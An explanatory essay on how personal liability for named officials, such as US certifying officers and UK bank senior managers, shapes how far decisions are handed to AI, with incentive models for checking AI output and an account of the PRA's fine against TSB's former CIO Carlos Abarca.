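# Named accountable individuals and how far decisions can be handed to AI

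## How personal liability could limit what is handed to AI

Some laws make one identified person liable for a decision, a document or an area of business, at the risk of losing their own money, licence, career or liberty. Bank executives, engineers, doctors, lawyers and certain government officials work under such rules. Most of the rules do not mention AI, but they may still limit how much an organisation hands to it, because the liable person has a reason to check the AI's output or refuse to use it.

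US federal agencies have certifying officers, who vouch for payments before the money goes out. According to *Job Aid 1*, a US Treasury training sheet, these officers must personally reimburse the government for an improper payment. In a hypothetical case, an AI system reads grant applications and sends a certifying officer 300 recommendations a day, each with a button to approve. If she approves a payment that the law forbids, she must repay it herself.

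The official is a *named accountable person*, an identified individual whom a law or licence makes personally answerable for a decision, document or business area. Her approval is a *sign-off*, a formal act, such as a signature, seal or certificate, by which a person takes responsibility for a piece of work. *Personal liability* means a penalty that falls on the individual, such as a fine, repayment, loss of licence, a ban or a conviction. *Delegation* means letting an AI system make a decision, or make a recommendation that people rarely change. An official who approves every case herself but overrules the system only once in ten thousand cases has therefore delegated the work.

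Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that penalties work on people because people reliably mind losing money, rank or freedom. An operator can delete or rewrite any aversion a software system has, so punishing the software achieves nothing. This is a reason to hold a named person accountable instead.

A larger worry might also lead someone to want these rules. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that governments have stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because they needed people at every level, including officials who use discretion and soldiers who can refuse an order. If AI replaces those people, that alignment weakens, even when each system does exactly what its owner asked. Their remedies include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect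 these to be mostly stopgaps, since companies may have strong economic reasons to delegate anyway. One attraction of personal liability over a general duty of oversight is that the firm gains from delegating, but the person whose signature it needs may get little of the gain and bear the loss. Not everyone accepts the premise, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanism in these gradual scenarios.

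### Answering for each decision, or for the system that makes them

US payment law ties liability to single decisions. A certifying official is responsible for the facts in each voucher (the request for payment), the arithmetic, and the legality of the payment. The official must repay the money if the payment was illegal or based on an inaccurate certificate. Engineering has a related idea called *responsible charge*, the degree of personal control a licensed engineer must have over work before sealing it.

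A law can instead hold someone responsible for the system that makes the decisions, or for the business area that uses it. A senior manager at a British bank may never see an individual loan application, but can be liable under *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 when the bank breaks a requirement in activities the manager was responsible for managing.

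When people answer for each decision, they can delegate only as many cases to AI as they can properly examine, at least while they keep examining them. An executive who answers for a whole system doesn't have this limit. She needs the power to turn the system off and evidence of how it performs overall, such as test results, error rates and complaints. She can let it decide a million cases if that evidence is good, but she has reason not to let it decide even a few if she can't get any.

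AI also changes who has real influence over the result. Schmitz and Bryson describe how computer systems move discretion from large numbers of front-line officials to a small number of designers and data analysts. If the law still holds the front-line official liable for every case, she answers for choices that other people made. Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) keeps that term for moral blame and uses "liability sink" for the legal burden. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse whose job has become supervising a medical chatbot, and who takes the blame for failing to catch its bad advice on medicines.

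The boundary between the two designs can shift. Another provision on GovInfo protects a certifying official who acts in good faith if a prescribed procedure left a voucher unaudited. Whoever reviews the agency's accounting system must then judge whether the procedure is adequate, which moves part of the burden from the individual payment to the procedure.

Laws also differ in how much fault they require. Under *strict liability*, a person is liable for a bad result whether or not they were careless. Certifying officers are close to this. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes them as liable for the amount of any payment that the law prohibits, unless they are granted relief under criteria in the statute. The criteria that the US Treasury lists include that the officer exercised due diligence and could not have been expected to uncover the problem, so carelessness is considered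 when deciding whether to grant relief. Under a *reasonable steps* standard, carelessness determines whether the person is liable in the first place. The UK Act applies this standard to senior managers, who are liable only if they failed to do what someone in their post could reasonably be expected to do.

Under strict liability, checking for errors helps a person only if it catches them, whereas under a reasonable-steps standard, evidence of having checked helps even when an error gets through. The reasonable-steps standard therefore gives managers a motive for *documented reliance*, a written record of why a person trusted a system, supplier or colleague, kept partly as a defence.

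### When a check pays

A small model shows when the grants official has a financial reason to look at a case before approving it. It uses five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the AI recommendation is wrong
- *d*, the chance that a check catches the error
- *q*, the chance that someone traces an uncaught error to her and punishes it
- *L*, the size of the penalty
- *c*, the cost to her of making the check

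A check pays when *p* × *d* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*.

All the figures for the official are invented. At first, *p* is 1%, *d* is 0.8, *q* is 5%, *L* is £200,000 and *c* is £20. A check saves her £80 in expected penalties for £20 of effort, so she checks. If the supplier then improves the system and the error rate falls to 0.1%, the same check saves her £8 and still costs £20, so she stops. With the other figures unchanged, she stops checking once the error rate falls below 0.25%, or one case in 400.

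As a system becomes more reliable, liability gives people less reason to check each case. Total harm need not fall, however, if the number of cases grows. At 300 cases a day and a 1% error rate, there are three errors a day. If lower costs per decision lead the office to take on 6,000 cases a day at a 0.1% error rate, there are six, and the official (or the larger team now doing her job) has less reason to look at any one case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same calculation among programmers who approve AI-written code, for whom a shallow review is rational when a missed defect feels remote, even if they mean to be careful.

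Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, an AI assistant errs with probability *p*, a worker chooses how hard to look for errors, and an employer who cannot observe effort pays according to accuracy. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the worker is indifferent to risk, the employer must pay at least a constant divided by *p* to keep effort above any fixed level. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore raises that minimum tenfold. Under more elaborate pay formulas, the minimum grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*, but still without limit. The result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists what a rational firm might do in response: limit its use of AI, rely on AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable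 system that keeps people attentive. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, likewise concludes that the best joint performance may require lower-quality AI.

A legal penalty differs from pay, though, in a way that helps the case for liability. Yin and colleagues assume that pay cannot drop below zero, so the employer has to fund the incentive, whereas a threatened penalty costs little unless it is imposed. To make the official check again at an error rate of 0.1%, a legislature could raise the penalty to just over £500,000. But people have limited assets. At 0.01% the penalty would have to exceed £5 million, which no ordinary official could pay, so the legislature would have to threaten her career or liberty instead. Better detection would also help. At 0.1%, raising the chance of punishment from 5% to 12.5% has the same effect as the £500,000 penalty.

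Yin and colleagues propose a different solution. The employer plants wrong recommendations in a small share of cases and pays a bonus for each one that the worker corrects. The worker's effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. A version with penalties would suit the grants office. If the office planted errors in 1% of cases, any deduction above £2,500 for a missed one would make the £20 check worthwhile. The sum is so much smaller because the office would know about every planted error the official missed. The scheme depends on the official being unable to tell planted errors from the AI's own, and on someone stopping the planted payments before the money leaves.

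All of this takes for granted that the official can spot the machine's mistakes. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a slightly different choice, between working out the answer oneself and accepting the AI's. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

where the two probabilities are the chances of being right, λ is the cost of effort, γ the reward for a correct result and β the penalty for a wrong one. Because effort is costly, it can be rational to follow a machine that is somewhat worse than oneself. Personal liability amounts to a large β, and it shrinks that margin towards zero. It cannot do more than that. Once the machine is more accurate than the person, a heavier penalty is one more reason to follow the machine. Someone who shares the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* and wants people to keep deciding for its own sake would then need a rule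 against delegation itself, because liability for bad results would be pushing the other way.

### The length of the working day

Even when a check is worth making, the official may not have time for it. At 10 minutes a check, she can check 48 cases in a 480-minute day, but a quota of 300 leaves her 96 seconds for each. If she checks 48 cases in full and approves the rest unread, she catches on average about 0.4 of the three errors expected each day at the original 1% error rate. Each check she has no time for would have been worth £80 to her.

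She could instead spread her time evenly across all 300 cases. Whether that helps depends on how quickly checking reveals errors. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) assume that checking has diminishing returns, so the first moments catch the most errors. One option they offer is an exponential curve. On that curve, if ten minutes catch 80% of errors, 96 seconds catch about 23%, and a quick look at all 300 cases catches more errors than a careful look at 48. That seems optimistic for a grant application, or for any file that a person has to read through before a mistake could become visible, because 96 seconds might then catch almost nothing.

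*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that reviewers do not gain hours when AI produces more output. It cites an InfoQ report that a system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week. Huang and colleagues add a time budget to their model and find that it can leave people too little time for thorough checking or manual work, which pushes them to delegate or to check less. Whoever sets a quota is therefore partly deciding how much people delegate, and often someone else signs off on the work.

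### Check, refuse, rubber-stamp or build a file

One way the official can respond is to keep checking, but selectively. If she knows which kinds of application the system tends to get wrong, she can use her 48 checks on those and skip the groups with an error rate below 0.25%. This works only if the system's errors follow a pattern. Knowledge at Wharton recommends such systems, arguing that AI that is predictably weak at some tasks is easier to oversee than AI that is uniformly reliable.

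She can refuse to delegate, which is how liability would limit the use of AI most directly. If she approved all 300 cases a day unread with the improved system, her expected penalty would be £10 a case, or £3,000 a day. Nobody who believed those numbers would keep the job on those terms. She would do the cases by hand and miss the quota, demand that her employer cover her losses, or leave. Where people do sign at such a pace for years, the real chance of punishment or the real penalty must be far smaller than in the example, which also gives them less reason to check.

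Better AI may lead some people who would have refused to sign to *rubber-stamp* instead, which means approving without a check that could have changed the result. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer reviewers who can decline a paper, accept it and shirk, or accept it and do the work. Above a certain level of AI capability, the less conscientious reviewers who used to decline start to accept and shirk, so the pool of reviewers grows and average effort falls. If signers behave the same way, employers will find them easier to recruit, but their signatures will be weaker evidence that they checked the decision.

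The change may also come suddenly. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates without checking. Small differences in checking skill can move a person from one of these to another, without a gradual shift that a supervisor might notice. A better AI system can even lower the quality of the final work, by leading people who are poor at checking to delegate when they would have done better alone. To show how the model's parameters could be estimated from real data, the researchers used one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every condition in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14. A difference of two cases is very weak evidence, and Huang and colleagues do not offer the exercise as a test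 of the model.

The signer in these models is rational and, in the basic versions, knows the error rate. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, is an additional problem. It causes *omission errors* (missing a problem the machine did not flag) and *commission errors* (following the machine when it is wrong). Huang and colleagues can represent part of this bias as a mistaken belief. In their model, a worker who overrates the AI delegates more than one who judges it correctly. A penalty does not correct this mistake, because a signer who underestimates the error rate also underestimates the penalty she should expect.

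The remaining response is a paper defence, which under a reasonable steps standard can serve the official better than a real check. Suppose she pastes a standard paragraph into each file, citing the system's test results and her grounds for trusting it. The paragraph catches no errors, but it costs her only £2 of effort and cuts the chance of punishment for an uncaught error from 5% to 1%. With an error rate of 1%, that reduction is worth £80 to her, the same as the real check. At 0.1%, each is worth £8, so the paragraph is still worth writing but the check, at £20, is not worth doing. Under strict liability, the paragraph would be worth nothing. Under reasonable steps, its value depends on what a court or regulator accepts. If the file protects her only when it records a check that could have changed the result, the paragraph does not protect her, and at the 0.1% error rate she is again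 weighing a real check's £8 benefit against its £20 cost.

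## Bank executives under the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes bank executives answer for whole areas of business, whether or not they saw the decision that went wrong. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when the state rescued several British banks and regulators punished very few of the people who had run them. At HBOS, which failed, the regulator at the time fined only one executive, Peter Cummings, £500,000. In 2013, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported that senior bankers could escape blame by saying they hadn't known about misconduct below them or that a committee had made the decision. It recommended that banks assign each important responsibility to one named person.

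Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. They applied the regime to banks in March 2016, to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later.

### From approval to penalty

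The main rules are in Part V of the Financial Services and Markets Act. A bank needs the regulators' approval before it can appoint someone to a senior post, such as chief executive or chief risk officer, and the regulators check that the person is fit for the job. The bank's application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business the person will manage. If something goes wrong in one of those parts, the manager will struggle to argue that a colleague was responsible for it.

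Regulators approve senior managers, but the bank itself must certify each year that staff below them are fit for their jobs if those jobs could do significant harm. One of the FCA's certified roles covers people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, so the regime already links named people to some automated decisions.

Conduct rules require nearly everyone at the bank to act with integrity and due care. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their area effectively. When they delegate a responsibility, they must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee how that person carries it out. This last rule was written for human deputies and is awkward to apply when the deputy is software.

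The Act also contains a *duty of responsibility*. Suppose a bank's lending system turns down applicants on grounds that break the FCA's rules. To penalise the head of lending under this duty, a regulator has to show four things:

- she was a senior manager at the bank
- the bank broke a requirement
- she was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach happened
- she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing

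The first three can mostly be established from records. The difficult disputes are usually about the fourth, and the regulator bears the burden of proof.

The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 originally put the burden of proof on the senior manager, who would have been liable for a breach in her area unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. In October 2015 the government announced that it would drop this reversed burden, and it planned at the same time to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other firms. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 replaced the rule with the present duty, which puts the burden on the regulator, before the rule had applied to any manager.

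If nobody can reconstruct why an AI system made a decision, it may be hard to say what a careful manager would have done about it. If the manager had borne the burden of proof, that uncertainty would have counted against her and given her a strong reason to avoid systems she could not explain. Under the present rule, the regulator bears the burden, so the uncertainty counts against the regulator. A manager who bought an opaque system without asking any questions would still be in trouble, because the regulator could point to that failure.

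### Few fines, and weak evidence on conduct

The FCA has opened dozens of investigations into senior managers since 2016, but only a handful have ended in fines. The first came in 2018, when the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system. The FCA also fined Staley £1.8 million and banned him from senior posts over what Barclays had told it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

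Both of Staley's cases concerned his own behaviour. Of these cases, only the TSB fine penalised a manager for how he had controlled a system, which is the kind of failure that matters when a bank hands decisions to AI. A manager who looked at this record would probably conclude that she is unlikely to be fined for poor oversight. But an investigation can last for years, and she needs fresh approval before she can take a senior post at another bank, so a regulator's doubts can damage her career even without a formal penalty.

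When the PRA evaluated the regime in December 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. This is weak evidence because the firms were judging their own conduct in a survey run by their supervisor. Researchers could test the regime better by comparing misconduct at banks and insurers between 2016 and 2018, when only the banks were under the new rules, although the two kinds of firm differ in many other ways.

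Recent reforms have mostly concerned paperwork. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed requiring fewer advance approvals and moving the certification rules out of the Act, but a named manager would still answer for each area.

### No separate manager for AI

In October 2022 the regulators asked firms whether the regime should have a senior post dedicated to AI. Most respondents thought the existing posts were enough, and the regulators did not add one for AI.

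A senior manager dedicated to AI would be more likely to understand the technology, and the regulator would know whom to contact. But banks use AI in lending, fraud detection, customer service and much else, so she would answer for results in businesses she did not run, and the head of lending could blame her for bad loans. Without such a post, the head of lending is accountable for lending, whatever methods the bank uses. Another executive is responsible for the bank's technology, and since 2024 the PRA has expected larger banks to give one senior manager overall responsibility for the risks of their models. A failure in a lending model could therefore involve three people, each of whom could reasonably say that another should have caught it.

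Britain has no regulations specific to AI, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, so it relies heavily on these general rules. The FCA has said that its reliance on the Senior Managers Regime, and on a general duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, is critical to keeping pace with the technology.

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the MPs wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI and the level of assurance it expects from them. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes that level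 of assurance as how well managers need to understand the systems they oversee. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October.

The committee wanted guidance to reduce harm, but guidance could also lead banks to delegate more decisions to AI. A manager who does not know what a regulator will accept has a reason to hold back. Once she has a list of steps, she can complete them and go ahead. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the steps would reveal a bad system.

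### Where Mills sees strain

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official there, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) sorts uses of AI into five levels according to the human's remaining role, adapting the roles from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Mills then judges how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each level.

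| Human role | Division of work | Mills's view of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | Works well |
| 2. Collaborator | The human and the AI work together | Works well |
| 3. Consultant | The AI recommends and the human decides | Works well, but the human may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| 4. Approver | The AI prepares an action and the human authorises it | Oversight becomes harder |
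| 5. Observer | The AI acts within set limits and the human monitors results | Meaningful control is hard to prove, and accountability is harder to exercise |

The levels describe the human's formal role, which can differ from the human's influence. A loan officer at level 3 who accepts every recommendation has delegated the decision as fully as one who presses an approve button at level 4. Mills's confidence in the regime at the first three levels therefore depends on people actually challenging the AI. He acknowledges elsewhere in the Review that oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack information or trust the output too readily. The regime would then come under strain as early as level 3, where banks already use AI widely.

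At the higher levels, Mills worries that the regulator may be unable to find someone who was responsible in practice for what an AI system does. The statement of responsibilities always names someone, so the difficulty must lie in the fourth part of the duty. Models can change after testing, and outside suppliers may control how they work. It could then be hard for a manager to show what reasonable steps she took, or for a regulator to show which ones she missed. Mills thinks it could help if future models are less opaque, and if better tools for testing models before and during use give managers information they can act on.

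The regime does not cover some harms. If several banks use similar models and all sell the same asset at once, the market may fall sharply even though each bank followed the rules. No manager would be accountable for the fall, because the duty of responsibility applies only when a firm has broken a requirement. Mills treats such risks as a matter for regulators watching the whole system, and personal liability at individual firms would do little to reduce them.

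Mills also argues that, in a technological arms race, personal accountability could discourage firms from pursuing "growth at all costs" and treating fines as a business expense. The reasoning is sound, because a ban from her profession would usually hurt an executive more than a fine the firm expected when it launched a product would hurt its shareholders. Mills offers no data, though, and says only that the regime "could" have this effect. With so few penalties for poor oversight, any such effect has to come from managers' fear of investigation or their sense of duty.

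His consultation does contain a hint that it works. Firms told him that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could give them more confidence to adopt delegated and autonomous AI, which suggests that uncertainty about personal liability is holding some of them back. But firms that want to use more AI have an interest in saying this, and none argued for changing the accountability model itself. They may support the model on principle, or prefer rules they know to a new law on AI, but if the regime seriously obstructed their plans, at least one firm would probably have complained.

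### Does the regime explain why banks hold back?

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published with the FCA on 26 October, found that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the survey's full set of questions had deployed AI agents, meaning systems that can take actions as well as produce text or predictions. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Most agents supported decisions that humans made and carried out. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

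Managers have allowed AI where a person still takes the decision, but not for actions that could put the firm in breach. This is roughly what one would expect if the regime restrained delegation. The same pattern would appear if managers thought the agents made too many mistakes, because a wrong payment costs the bank money whether or not anyone is personally liable for it.

Firms mostly gave reasons other than the regime for limiting their use of AI. Legal 500 lists information security, operational resilience and limited transparency among the prominent constraints on adoption. According to Lewis Silkin, firms in the survey named data protection and privacy law as the largest regulatory burden, followed by international rules such as the EU's AI Act. UK data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when software alone takes a significant decision about them, so a bank that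 keeps a person in its lending process may be obeying that law.

Firms are also responsible for the AI agents they deploy. In a joint statement of 30 October, which Legal 500 summarises, the FCA and three other regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce this responsibility. So a bank would have reason to be careful even if its executives faced no personal risk.

The regime may still be a factor behind these answers. A chief operating officer who fears a personal penalty for a security failure would probably name security as her concern in a survey. Personal liability may make executives take such problems more seriously, and a list of constraints does not show how much of their concern comes from liability rather than from the problems themselves.

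Comparing firms in other countries is a little more informative. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. All four are American, and although some have British subsidiaries under the regime, they would hardly set a worldwide trading policy to protect a few managers in London. Fear of large and sudden losses is a simpler explanation for their caution.

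A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. The large gap between this result and the British 2% is more likely due to different survey questions than to personal liability, since "autonomy" could include an agent that sorts emails unaided, while the British figure counts only "broad" autonomy.

 

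Firms' use of the AI they already have suggests that restraint is not strong. An executive who answers for a system has reason to demand evidence of how it performs. Yet Lewis Silkin reports that only 24% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems from outside suppliers, against 77% for systems they had built themselves. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, and for these, Legal 500 reports, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Senior managers have evidently accepted important systems that their firms do not understand well.

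The controls also appear weaker in practice than in policy. Almost all firms (94%) had a firm-wide AI policy and 84% had a central governance forum, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common than checks before launch. Someone who answers for a system over several years needs monitoring most, because a model that passed its tests can deteriorate later. Policies and approval records are easier to produce, and a manager could use them as evidence of having relied on the firm's controls. The survey cannot show that managers created them for that purpose, and monitoring is also harder to do.

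All these figures are self-reported and cover only the firms that took part. The ten largest users of AI among them accounted for 43% of the reported systems, so a percentage of firms is a poor guide to how many decisions AI influences. On this evidence, reliability, security and other law explain most of the caution, and the regime may add a little. Firms that only provide payment services or electronic money are outside the regime, so comparing them with banks would be a better test of its effect. If they gave AI agents markedly more freedom than banks did for the same kind of payment, personal liability would be a more convincing explanation.

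### In the loop or on the hook

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has doubted that a human can be in the loop for every action an AI agent takes. If a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person spends one minute checking each, the bank needs 21 people working eight-hour days with no breaks, and a minute may be too short to find a problem. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants say established ideas of control are under strain as agents move into core processes.

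Mills has insisted that a human must be "on the hook". This is compatible with Breeden's position, which concerns who approves each action, while Mills is talking about who answers for the results. A senior manager can answer for a million actions she never saw, as she already does for the work of thousands of employees. Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, made a similar comparison in November 2026. According to Legal 500's summary, he said that delegation is not new to finance, and neither is the risk that whoever acts for you has different aims.

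A trader who hides losses can lose his certificate and his career, so he has his own reasons to behave, and his manager can rely on them to some extent. An AI agent has no such reasons. When a bank replaces certified staff with agents, the lower levels of the regime apply to fewer people, and more of the responsibility falls on the senior manager.

A senior manager may not become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for the failures of a system she had little control over, because the law requires only the steps that someone in her position could reasonably take. If she took them, she is not liable. The bank may still pay a fine, but nobody is personally liable for what the AI agents did.

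## When a manager may rely on a system or supplier

The duty of responsibility allows senior managers at British banks to rely on work they have not checked themselves, as long as they take reasonable steps. Under *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, a chapter of the FCA's Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual, the regulator compares those steps with what a competent manager would have done at that time, in the same position, with the same responsibilities and in the same circumstances. A manager who approved an AI system in 2026 should therefore not be liable in 2029 for skipping a test that did not exist when she approved it.

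The chapter lists 18 factors, and the FCA can consider others. The ones that bear most on AI systems and suppliers ask whether the manager:

- considered the available information with reasonable care and reached a reasonable conclusion
- delegated to someone with the necessary competence and skill, and oversaw the work
- monitored the controls in her area, and corroborated and challenged what people told her where appropriate
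- dealt promptly with problems she knew about or should have known about
- kept an appropriate understanding of what she had delegated
- sought an adequate explanation, or an independent expert opinion, on matters outside her expertise
- assessed the risks before expanding the business, and monitored highly profitable activities

Apart from the one on delegation, these factors apply fairly easily to software. If a new lending model suddenly made a loan book far more profitable, the last factor would give the manager a reason to find out why. None of the 18 factors requires her to explain how a model works, but if she isn't an expert, she has to get an adequate explanation from someone else.

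The FCA also says it will not take action over behaviour that it considers to be in line with its guidance at the time. This makes guidance valuable to managers and helps explain why lawyers keep asking for it. In January, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures.

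### The letter Carlos Abarca relied on

The most useful case on relying on a supplier is the PRA's 2023 fine against Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, though it did not involve AI. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) describes it as the first enforcement action for a breach of the senior manager conduct rules. Abarca had broken the rule that senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their area complies with regulation. That rule is separate from the duty of responsibility, and the PRA applied its own policy, not the FCA's manual. But the two regulators worked closely to keep their approaches to the duty consistent, according to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*, so the case is a reasonable guide to how either would think.

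The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the case in detail. TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, still ran on computer systems belonging to Lloyds, its former owner. In December 2015 it decided to move to a new platform, which SABIS, the IT arm of its new Spanish parent, would build and operate. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. His statement of responsibilities covered the migration, and he was also responsible for the outsourcing relationship with SABIS.

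SABIS in turn depended on 85 subcontractors, with whom TSB had no contracts for this work. According to an October 2017 risk report to the board, TSB still couldn't see all the risks in SABIS's service. Another report that month, which Abarca helped produce, described problems with the few services that had already moved, some caused by defects that testing had missed. By February 2018 SABIS still hadn't finished developing its method for managing its own suppliers.

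TSB asked SABIS for assurance that the platform would perform. On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three replied within a day, and on 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca with early test results. It admitted that a few tests remained, but said it felt comfortable that these would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth subcontractor replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback arrangement with Lloyds. All but one of these assurances came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests.

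On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board. One paragraph repeated that SABIS would have done what the contract required by the launch, and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The next day the board considered a 972-page memorandum recommending the migration. The confirmation letter was in an electronic data room but not in the board's papers.

TSB moved its customers that weekend. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it. Going back to the Lloyds platform was practically impossible.

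The PRA found that Abarca knew tests were outstanding when he received the letter, but did not ask SABIS to update it. He did not ask for further formal confirmation from the subcontractors, or check whether SABIS had critically assessed their replies. He also did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early services had problems. The subcontractors' contracts met the PRA's rules, but the PRA said he could not rely on that alone.

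Before signing, he should have asked which tests SABIS had finished, what the results were, and what the subcontractors' caveats meant for the launch. He didn't need to read any code to ask this. SABIS completed the remaining tests on 17 April, so he could have asked for a letter confirming that before the board made its decision. He should also have shown the board SABIS's earlier letter, so that the directors could see how much of it was expectation rather than completed work. If the answers had been poor, he could have recommended a delay, which he knew was possible because he had helped to bring about a postponement in September 2017.

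The PRA based Abarca's fine on his income in the tax year before the breach ended, which was £777,356.86. It applied a rate of 15% for the seriousness of the breach, which gave £116,600 after rounding. It found no profit to recover, and made no adjustment for his cooperation, his clean record or deterrence. He settled early, which reduced the fine by 30% to £81,620, or about 10.5% of that year's income. The PRA made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness.

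Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The direct causes of the failure were mostly configuration, capacity and coding problems, and better questions might not have exposed them. SABIS might have answered those questions with a more confident letter. The PRA claimed that Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses and contributed to the disruption, but it did not claim that he could have prevented the failure.

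### How far the case carries over to AI

A bank that buys an AI system is often in much the same position as TSB. It has a contract with a software vendor, but the vendor may build its product on a model from another company, with which the bank has no contract. After the Abarca case, a manager would be unwise to accept the vendor's claim that the model is accurate and fair just because it is in writing and the contract is sound. She needs to know what the vendor has tested and what it found.

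Abarca could expect answers from SABIS because it belonged to the same group as TSB and was building a platform for it. A medium-sized bank, by contrast, has little power to make a large AI company open its records, so it may have to test the system from outside by giving it applications and examining the results. That is often possible with a lending model, whereas TSB could not fully rehearse the moment when millions of customers would start using a new platform.

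TSB's customers noticed the failure almost immediately, but a lending model could wrongly refuse people for years without any of them realising, so a manager who relies on a vendor's word is less likely to be found out. But a bank can turn the model off if it has kept its old lending process, whereas TSB could not reverse its migration. It would therefore be reasonable to accept less certainty before launching a lending model than before an irreversible migration, provided that the bank monitors the model closely afterwards.

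Abarca had a supplier's assurance and a contract, which 81% of firms in the 2026 survey relied on for their highly material outside systems. Those firms would not necessarily all fail the test the PRA applied to him, because a firm can check a vendor's assurance as well as rely on it. Whether a manager at one of these firms took reasonable steps would depend on what she did after receiving the assurance.

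### The FCA's examples of October 2026

The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published on 19 October 2026, include firms that relied on vendors' assurances without challenging or testing them, National Law Review reports. Another firm had to redesign a product because its underlying model was retired. The publication contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA calls its examples illustrative and says they create no new requirements.

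Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for each senior manager to be accountable for AI in her own business area and to own its risks from the design stage. She need not be a technical expert, but she must understand the system well enough to oversee and challenge it. The questions Abarca failed to ask are good examples of this kind of challenge.

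The FCA has warned that manual review can create a false sense of comfort while problems in the model or its governance remain, and that it can become a box-ticking exercise, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Mondaq adds that a firm that relies heavily on people to prevent bad outcomes should consider whether to change the model or how the firm uses it. A manager who defends a model by saying that staff review its decisions should therefore expect to be asked how often staff change those decisions.

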